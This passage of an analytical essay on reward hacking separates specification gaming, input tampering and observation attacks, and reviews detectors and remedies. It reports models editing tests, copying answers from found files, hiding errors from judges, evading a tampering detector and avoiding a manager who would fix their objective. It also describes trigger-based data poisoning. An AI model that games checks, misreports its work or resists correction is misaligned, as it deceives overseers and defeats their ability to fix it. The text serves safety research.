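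Most of these detectors respond to symptoms rather than to the causes they are named after. The detector for specification gaming compares the observed reward with the true reward. A robot that played a recording would set it off as easily as the boat in the lagoon, and designers who could measure the true reward would hardly need it. The detector for tampering looks for odd patterns in the reward, such as sudden jumps, but an agent that discovers a loophole can also produce a jump, and a recording of ordinary work might not. The detector for "wireheading" gives better evidence of a cause, because it checks whether anyone has altered the reward signal or gained unauthorised access to the program that computes it. The paper's figures deserve some caution because it is careless in places. For example, it wrongly lists the later paper on reward tampering under the same authors as the 2017 paper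 on corrupt rewards.

Zheng and colleagues' system comes closest to identifying a cause. It records events on the evaluator's side, such as which files the agent could read, what it changed, what it submitted and where the score came from. These records let the system distinguish runs in which the agent used a loophole from runs in which one was only available. In 60 replays of known exploits, it correctly reported an exploit in 50, reported only an unused loophole in 2 and returned no verdict in 8. In 84 honest runs, it was right in 71, wrongly reported an exploit in 3 and returned no verdict in 10. Overall, it was right in 96 percent of the cases where it returned a verdict and 84 percent of all cases. A language model given only the agent's transcript was right 36 percent of the time.

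The system can identify tampering more reliably than gaming, because its mechanical checks can show that an agent changed a protected file but not that an untampered rule rewarded the wrong thing. To identify gaming, it relies on language models that compare the agent's work with a description of the intended task. It attributes the fault to the task unless there is positive evidence against the agent.

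A detector can be useful without identifying the cause. *HackBench*, the benchmark in *Aligning Autoresearch*, requires a monitor to identify the commands in which the agent hacked its score. An investigator could then apply the three tests to a few commands instead of thousands.

### A sensor fault that nobody made

The house robot that stands in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor does not fit neatly into any category. The answer to the payment test is clearly no, since a working sensor would have reported little reward there. The answer to the outsider test is also no. The reference test is harder to apply. The robot caused the false reading, since the sensor would have stayed dry and accurate if the robot had stayed in the kitchen. But the weakness in the sensor would have existed whatever the robot did.

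Everitt and colleagues define tampering more finely, as making a condition fail that the designers were relying on. The designers of a house robot presumably relied on the sensor staying dry, so by this definition the robot tampers if it steps into the shower.

Suppose one of the warehouse cameras has shown a frozen picture of busy shelves since it was installed, and the robot learns to idle underneath it. The robot has learned to exploit a broken sensor, which fits none of the three categories. This is not specification gaming, because the rule would not have rewarded idling if the image had been accurate. It is not input tampering, because the image would have been false whatever the robot did, and it is not an adversarial observation, because no outsider chose to falsify the image.

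Exploiting an existing fault can be tampering. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run any code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent could use it to set its own score. This would be tampering even though nobody planted the bug, because the agent would be changing how the game computes the score. The test is whether the agent changes the reward process, which is easier to decide if the designers have written down how that process should work.

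### A hand in front of an object

In the 2017 experiment with a simulated robot hand, the agent held the hand between the camera and the object, and human judges thought it was grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* gives this as an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators.

Asking whether the agent would have been rewarded on accurate input doesn't settle this case, because it isn't clear what the input was. The image accurately showed a hand in front of the object. If the image was the input, the judges rewarded the wrong thing on accurate information, which makes this specification gaming. If the input was the judges' belief about the grasp, that belief was false and they would not have approved had they known the truth, which makes it input tampering.

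Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a more exact account of human judges who see only part of what happened. Let *G* be the true return of a run, and let *G*_obs be the return that a judge expects after seeing the available observations. The judge's *overestimation error* is

max(0, *G*_obs − *G*).

If a grasp is worth 1 and the misleading view makes the judge 80 percent sure that the hand has grasped the object when it hasn't, the judge's estimate *G*_obs is 0.8, the true value *G* is 0, and the error is 0.8. A hand that gripped the object in full view would produce no error. Comparing a policy's average error with a reference policy's shows how much the policy misleads the judge.

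Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software and can discard error messages. When no error appears, the judge can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation. If the judge assumes nothing failed, training on the judge's feedback teaches the assistant to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't must make its results look better than they are, give up some true reward to make a good impression, or both. The problem disappears if the judge knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, because such a judge could work out the average result without seeing anything.

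This measure requires a record that the judge didn't have, such as the simulator's data on contact between the hand and the object. It shows that the policy misled the judge, but not which failure occurred, because an agent that exploits a bad camera angle and an agent that moves the camera could cause the same error.

Everitt and colleagues' test, changing the relevant fact to see whether the input changes, gives a more definite answer. If the object had been a little farther behind the hand, the picture would have looked almost the same, so the image no longer carried the information the judges needed. That favours calling it input tampering. But a single camera always shows depth poorly, and the designers never specified where the hand was allowed to be, so gaming remains a reasonable description.

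### Data that is harmless on its own

An outsider who supplies bad training data can make a model misbehave long after they have gone. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the researchers supplied poisoned data themselves and found that it can have little effect until someone adds clean data.

Researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained no German. A model trained on only these examples never answered in German. A model trained on these examples plus 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

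Another experiment trained the model on examples of reward hacking, each with a prompt that asked it only to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, 6.7 percent of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean answers under a normal prompt, the figure rose to 15.7 percent.

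Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples help the model work out what the bad behaviour goes with. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, and training tends to link the behaviour to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the behaviour that appears when a prompt contains the name is

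*L* = 1/(1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*_c)),

where *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the paper's values of 50 and 1,500, *L* is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the resemblance to the measured 72 percent is weak evidence for the explanation.

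In this case the outsider test gives a mixed result. When the finished model answers Michael in German, it has read the prompt correctly and nobody is falsifying anything, so an investigator who looked only at deployment would see a model with a bad habit. Applying the test to the training period as well reveals the outsider, because the model would not have the habit without the poisoned examples. But the habit also depends on the clean examples, so the test points to whoever innocently supplied those too.

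One could refine the test by asking which party supplied something false. This works for the same paper's experiment with images of handwritten digits, where the poisoned examples had wrong labels. It doesn't work for the number lists, which contained no claim that could be false. For those, the investigator would need to know where each batch of data came from and retrain the model with different combinations of batches, because checking each batch separately could miss the problem. The result is also hard to call a flawed objective, because the model received no reward and learned a behaviour with a trigger by imitation.

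### Profiting from someone else's falsehood

Suppose a stranger hangs a photograph of full shelves in front of the scoring camera. The robot stays idle even though it notices that it earns points while standing still and its own navigation camera shows that the shelves are empty.

The reference test shows that the robot did not falsify the image, because the image would have been false whatever the robot did. The outsider test indicates that the stranger did. But the stranger did not make the robot idle, and the robot could still have done its job by sorting parcels despite the photograph. The tests identify who falsified the signal, but not who took advantage of it. Zheng and colleagues' distinction between having a loophole and using it covers this case, because the stranger created the loophole and the robot used it. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the robot has not tampered,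 since it did not cause the failure of any condition the designers relied on.

That changes if the robot helps to keep the photograph in place. Suppose a worker comes to clean the camera on Wednesday, and the robot parks where the ladder should go. Until then, the image would have been false whatever the robot did. Afterwards, it is false only because the robot got in the way. Running the reference test separately for each moment shows that the stranger is responsible for the false image before Wednesday and that the robot tampered from Wednesday on.

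None of this shows whether the robot knew what it was doing. A robot that had only learned that idling brings reward would behave the same way at first. To test this, the owners could cover its navigation camera in some trials and see whether it still treats the photograph differently from a real view of the shelves. The result would show what information the robot uses, but not necessarily whether it understands that the image is false.

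### An assistant that hides the wrong answers

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that share their user's goals exactly but don't fully know what those goals are. In one example, a user asks for a list of available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions won't work with the user's other software but has no way to tell the user, so it removes them from the list.

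By the reference test, this looks like tampering. An assistant that passed on the full list would have given the user more information, so the assistant caused the gap. But the omission also makes the task more likely to succeed. If four of the ten available versions work, shortening the list to those four raises the success rate of a user who picks at random from 40 percent to 100 percent.

Emmons and colleagues offer two definitions of interference. At the level of a single *action*, an assistant interferes if another action would have had the same effect on the world but given the user more information. Removing versions from the list counts as interference under this definition. At the level of the whole *policy*, interference depends on how much the user learns given what the assistant does in every situation. A user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't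 work learns something from the shortened list that the full list would not have revealed, so the assistant has not interfered under this second definition. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant and user can always achieve the best possible result without policy-level interference, but that achieving it sometimes requires action-level interference.

This resolves the case of the list if the user knows the policy, but not every case of helpful interference. In another example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. The user makes mistakes, more often when the difference in value seems small. The chance of choosing correctly is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the difference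 in expected value.

With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4. The user picks it 98 percent of the time and gains 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user picks the better setting 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9 percent of the time when it is worth 7, for an average gain of 3.86. The summary is slightly better for the user, but choosing it counts as interference under both definitions.

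Neither definition distinguishes help from harm, because both measure information. To tell whether the user was helped or harmed, one has to compare the user's true reward with what it would have been under the reference policy, which requires knowing what the user really wants.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four variants, which Belenky and colleagues summarise. The table adds a warehouse example of each variant and classifies it using the three tests.

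| Variant | How the measure and the goal come apart | Warehouse example | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Their correlation weakens as optimisation increases | The owners keep the top scorer of a thousand robots, which mostly had lucky camera errors | None of the three |
| Extremal | Past some point, a higher score goes with a worse result | A robot lifts and replaces one parcel all night | Specification gaming |
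| Causal | They share a cause, and raising the measure does not affect that cause | A robot plays a recording of work it has not done | Input tampering |
| Adversarial | An optimiser actively exploits the gap between them | A robot tries every trick it can find and keeps the one that pays best | Gaming or tampering |

The variants match the failures less closely than they appear to in the table. Belenky and colleagues illustrate the causal variant with a language model that writes passing tests without improving the program. If the score depends on the number of passing tests, that is gaming. Their example of the adversarial variant is an agent that reads the expected answers from the scoring program, and their example of the extremal variant is an agent that writes a hollow program to satisfy the checks. By the payment test, both are gaming if the checks run as written on the program's real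 output.

Manheim and Garrabrant's variants describe how a measure fails when someone optimises it, which can help a designer decide how hard to let an agent optimise. The three tests instead identify which part of the system went wrong and who was responsible. The swapped aisle signs do not fit any of the variants, because a robot whose score measured the task perfectly would still have followed the signs to the wrong aisle.

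## Which remedies work for which failure?

A stored map of the warehouse might have kept the robot from following the swapped signs, but a better scoring rule would not have. But even the map would not stop the robot from playing a recording to its camera. Some invented hourly figures illustrate the limits of each remedy.

### Three repairs in the warehouse

Suppose the robot can spend an hour in one of three ways. Putting ten parcels in their proper aisles earns 10 points and is worth 10 to the owners. Lifting and replacing one parcel earns 30 points but is worth only 1. Playing a recording earns 40 points and is worth nothing, so a robot that maximises its points will play the recording.

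The stranger adds a separate problem by swapping the signs on two aisles. If all of an hour's parcels belong in those aisles, honest effort still earns 10 points but is worth 0.

The owners have three repairs in mind:

- They could pay only once for each parcel label. Reshelving one parcel would then earn 1 point, but the recording shows a different label each time and would still earn 40.
- They could put a scale under the shelves and pay the lower of two counts, the camera's count of placements and the scale's count of weight increases. The recording adds no weight, so it would earn 0. Each replacement does add weight, so reshelving would still earn 30.
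- They could have the robot check every sign against a stored map. Honest effort would be worth 10 again on the nights when the stranger visits, but the points for reshelving and for the recording would not change.

| Behaviour | Worth | Points, original rule | Points, distinct labels | Points, camera and scale | Points, labels and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
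| Honest work, signs swapped | 0 (10 with the map) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reshelving one parcel | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Playing a recording | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The two repairs to the score work well only together, so testing them one at a time would make both look nearly useless. If the owners reward only distinct labels, the robot goes on playing the recording. If they only add the scale, it switches to reshelving, and an hour of its time is worth 1 to them instead of 0. With both repairs, honest work earns the highest score, and an hour is worth 10.

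The robot can still cheat in one way, by playing the recording while it repeatedly reshelves a parcel. The camera records 40 different labels, the scale registers 30 increases, and the robot earns 30 points for an hour of work worth 1. A scale that subtracted a count whenever a parcel came off the shelf would prevent this. *The Verification Horizon* argues similarly that no fixed reward for coding agents stays effective as the model improves, so the checks have to improve with it.

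### What each remedy depends on

The table extends this reasoning to six broader kinds of remedy and gives the condition for each.

| Remedy | Specification gaming | Input tampering | Observation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better objective | Works if the rule's inputs differ between good and bad work | Works if the agent's recorded history reveals the tampering | Doesn't help a frozen policy |
| Design that removes the incentive to tamper | Doesn't help | Works if the design's assumptions hold, for example that the rule interprets the agent's beliefs correctly | Doesn't help |
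| Independent cross-check | Works if the second source measures the task itself | Works if the agent can't falsify both sources | Works if the outsider can't falsify both sources |
| Cautious optimisation | Works if most high-scoring behaviours are good ones | Works if few high-scoring behaviours involve tampering | Little help if every good policy relies on the false signal |
| Robust policy | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Works if the falsehood stays within the limits used in training and one action suits everything within them |
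| Restricted access | Works if it removes the loophole | Works if it closes every route to the inputs | Works if the outsider can't reach what the agent reads |

One way to improve an objective is to change the evidence used to compute the reward. The Qwen team trained models to build web pages and at first had a language model judge the code and some screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The team then had a program click through each page in a live browser and based the reward on what happened. The code stopped growing, and the pages did better on held-out tasks.

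Restricting a model's access prevents only the kinds of cheating that need that access. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in standard programming benchmarks to contradict the written task, so a model could pass only by cheating. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but not from writing code that recognised a particular test. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 used several methods, so it could still cheat in other ways.

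Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing. This is partly due to the experiment's design, because a model is unlikely to produce a particular wrong answer it has never seen. Hiding the tests also made the models do worse on the original, solvable problems.

Combining several restrictions can reduce exploits much more than any one of them alone. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models long tasks with shortcuts available. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log but instead copied the answers from a file it found. When Thaman removed the folder containing that file, the model did the search. Thaman also combined four measures: less access to files, stricter protection of the scoring, checks on each step and randomised intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed (83.2 percent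 before, 82.8 after). The best single measure cut exploits by 42 percent.

Thaman made the tasks harder to do honestly by adding data and tightening limits, while keeping the same shortcuts available, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8 percent, which is too small a change to mean much on its own, but the rise across all the models is a reason not to trust a low rate measured on easy tasks.

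Restrictions can also hinder honest work. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns that limited permissions can make a task hard in uninteresting ways, and recommends giving the agent free access while making the scoring resistant to tricks.

Some ways of gaming a task are difficult to block in advance. The Qwen team removed later versions of the code from its programming tasks and switched off the network where a task didn't need it, but the model still found an existing solution in about 4 percent of attempts. Those attempts passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall. This is specification gaming because the tests accurately recorded that the copied solution worked.

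The team therefore added a monitor that checked each attempt's commands, edits and network use, and lowered the reward for attempts it flagged as suspicious. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed without being flagged rose from 40 to 61 percent, while the share that passed but were flagged fell from 29 to 0.6 percent. The total pass rate fell from 69 to 61 percent, so the model appeared less capable even though it passed more often without being flagged. However, the team used the same monitor for training and for these measurements, so the figures don't account for any shortcuts it missed.

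Cautious optimisation works better when there are more good alternatives. If the warehouse robot picked at random among the three behaviours that score at least 10, an average hour would be worth 3.7, compared with 0 when it maximises. If it had nine honest routes, as well as reshelving and the recording, the average would be 8.3.

Other cautious methods are meant to identify rewards that deserve less trust. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes earlier work that averages the parameters of several reward models to smooth out their individual errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes giving less weight to rewards when both the models' estimates and people's judgments are uncertain. Neither approach would help much against a convincing recording, because every model would make the same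 mistake with high confidence.

### Robust training when the agent wants the false signal

Robust training, as in the model of Zhang and colleagues, assumes that a false observation reduces the agent's reward. But when a robot plays a recording to the camera that scores it, the false image increases its reward, and the robot isn't misled by it.

The training penalty grows with how much a false observation could change the agent's action, so it can even favour the wrong robot. A robot that plays its recording whatever it sees never changes its action, so its penalty is zero. An honest robot has to respond to signs and labels, so it will usually be penalised. Suppose the owners have made the recording less rewarding, so that it earns 9 points and honest work earns 10. If the penalty takes 2 points from the honest robot, its score falls to 8, and training now favours the recording.

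An agent that copes better with its surroundings may also exploit a bad objective better. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents flawed rewards in four environments and varied how capable the agents were, partly by changing how noisy their observations were. More capable agents often earned a higher observed reward and a lower true one, and the true reward sometimes dropped suddenly once agents passed a certain level of ability. This suggests that designers should repair the objective before they make the agent more robust, although the study did not test robust training.

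### A tampering-proof design with a bad objective

Suppose the owners keep the original rule but find a design that removes all incentive to tamper. The robot leaves the camera alone and spends the night lifting one parcel and putting it back, because that earns 30 points an hour and honest work earns 10. Removing the incentive to tamper has raised the value of an hour only from 0 to 1.

Everitt and colleagues accept this limit. They conclude that their designs prevent an incentive to tamper but do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward.

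Some of these designs can make the bad objective harder to fix. The agent that avoided its user went on collecting rocks, and a warehouse robot built the same way would have a reason to avoid the manager who comes to install the distinct-labels rule. This is because the new rule would make it switch to honest work, which earns 10 points an hour under its current rule instead of 30.

### Decoupled approval and an outsider

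Decoupled approval works only if the error in a grade doesn't depend on which action the supervisor is grading. An outsider who can see which action is being graded and alter the grade can break that condition.

Suppose the robot chooses between shelving a parcel and leaving it by the back door, where a thief can collect it. The manager grades shelving 1 and the back door 0. Let *p* be the robot's current probability of choosing the back door, and let *g*_door and *g*_shelf be the grades it receives. With the policy-gradient method of Uesato and colleagues, the average change in the log-odds of using the back door is proportional to

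*p*(1 − *p*)(*g*_door − *g*_shelf).

With the manager's own grades, the last factor is 0 − 1, so the robot learns to shelve. But if the thief adds 2 only when the question is about the back door, the factor becomes 2 − 1, and the robot learns to leave parcels outside.

Giving an action a low starting probability offers some protection when the action inflates its own grade, but not here, because the thief can change the grade whenever the question comes up. The owners need a channel that the thief can neither read nor alter. This is a form of restricted access, and changing how the robot samples its actions cannot replace it.

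### When nobody knows the cause

The owners will often know only that the robot's points look good and customers are complaining. The most useful first step is to get a count from a source with different weaknesses, such as a worker who checks the aisles against the delivery list. Restricting access could also help with any of the three failures, but only if the owners know which access to restrict.

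In the warehouse, the count also narrows down the cause. Ten parcels in the wrong aisles point to the signs, one parcel in the right place points to reshelving, and no parcels suggests a problem with the camera's picture. The last result would not show whether the robot or a stranger was responsible, so the owners should save the logs, the scoring program and a copy of the policy before they change anything. They should also stop training on the score. That delays any real improvement and won't remove a bad habit the robot already has, but it stops a false reward from doing further damage.

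If the owners think there is a 20 percent chance that something is wrong, and they would lose 9 or 10 in each bad hour, they expect to lose about 2 an hour. A count that costs 2 is therefore worth doing if the failure would otherwise last more than about an hour.

Stopping the robot would give up an expected 8 points an hour and save nothing, because even the worst failure in this example leaves the owners no worse off than an idle robot would. An agent that can delete files or send private messages could leave them worse off. At the same 20 percent chance of failure, stopping such an agent is worthwhile once a failure could do more than 40 points of damage an hour.

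Everitt and colleagues (2017) also suggest that an agent with several sources of evidence is likely to be safest. They compare it to a person, who learns values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from parents' judgements. This works only if the sources fail independently. If the camera and the scale both report through one computer, anyone who controls that computer can falsify both counts.

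Developers can give a coding agent a way to stop and ask. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, and on their harder set of impossible problems this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. The developers did not have to know which trick a model would otherwise have used, and performance on the solvable problems fell only slightly. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It would also do little for an agent that follows a planted instruction without noticing anything wrong.

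Stricter wording takes even less work, but it is less dependable. The strictest prompt that Zhong and colleagues tried reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 percent on short problems, but a similar change reduced it only from 66 to 54 percent on the harder set. Meek and colleagues used a sentence to undo most of the benefit of written principles. An outsider could plant the same kind of sentence in text the model reads, and it might bring back a failure that the developers thought they had fixed.

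Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers who have a detector for tampering use it to decide whether to deploy a system. The agent in their experiment learned to evade a detector that was part of its reward, and keeping the detector out of the reward avoids this. But the developers may then have to discard systems they have already paid to train, including some that the detector flagged by mistake.
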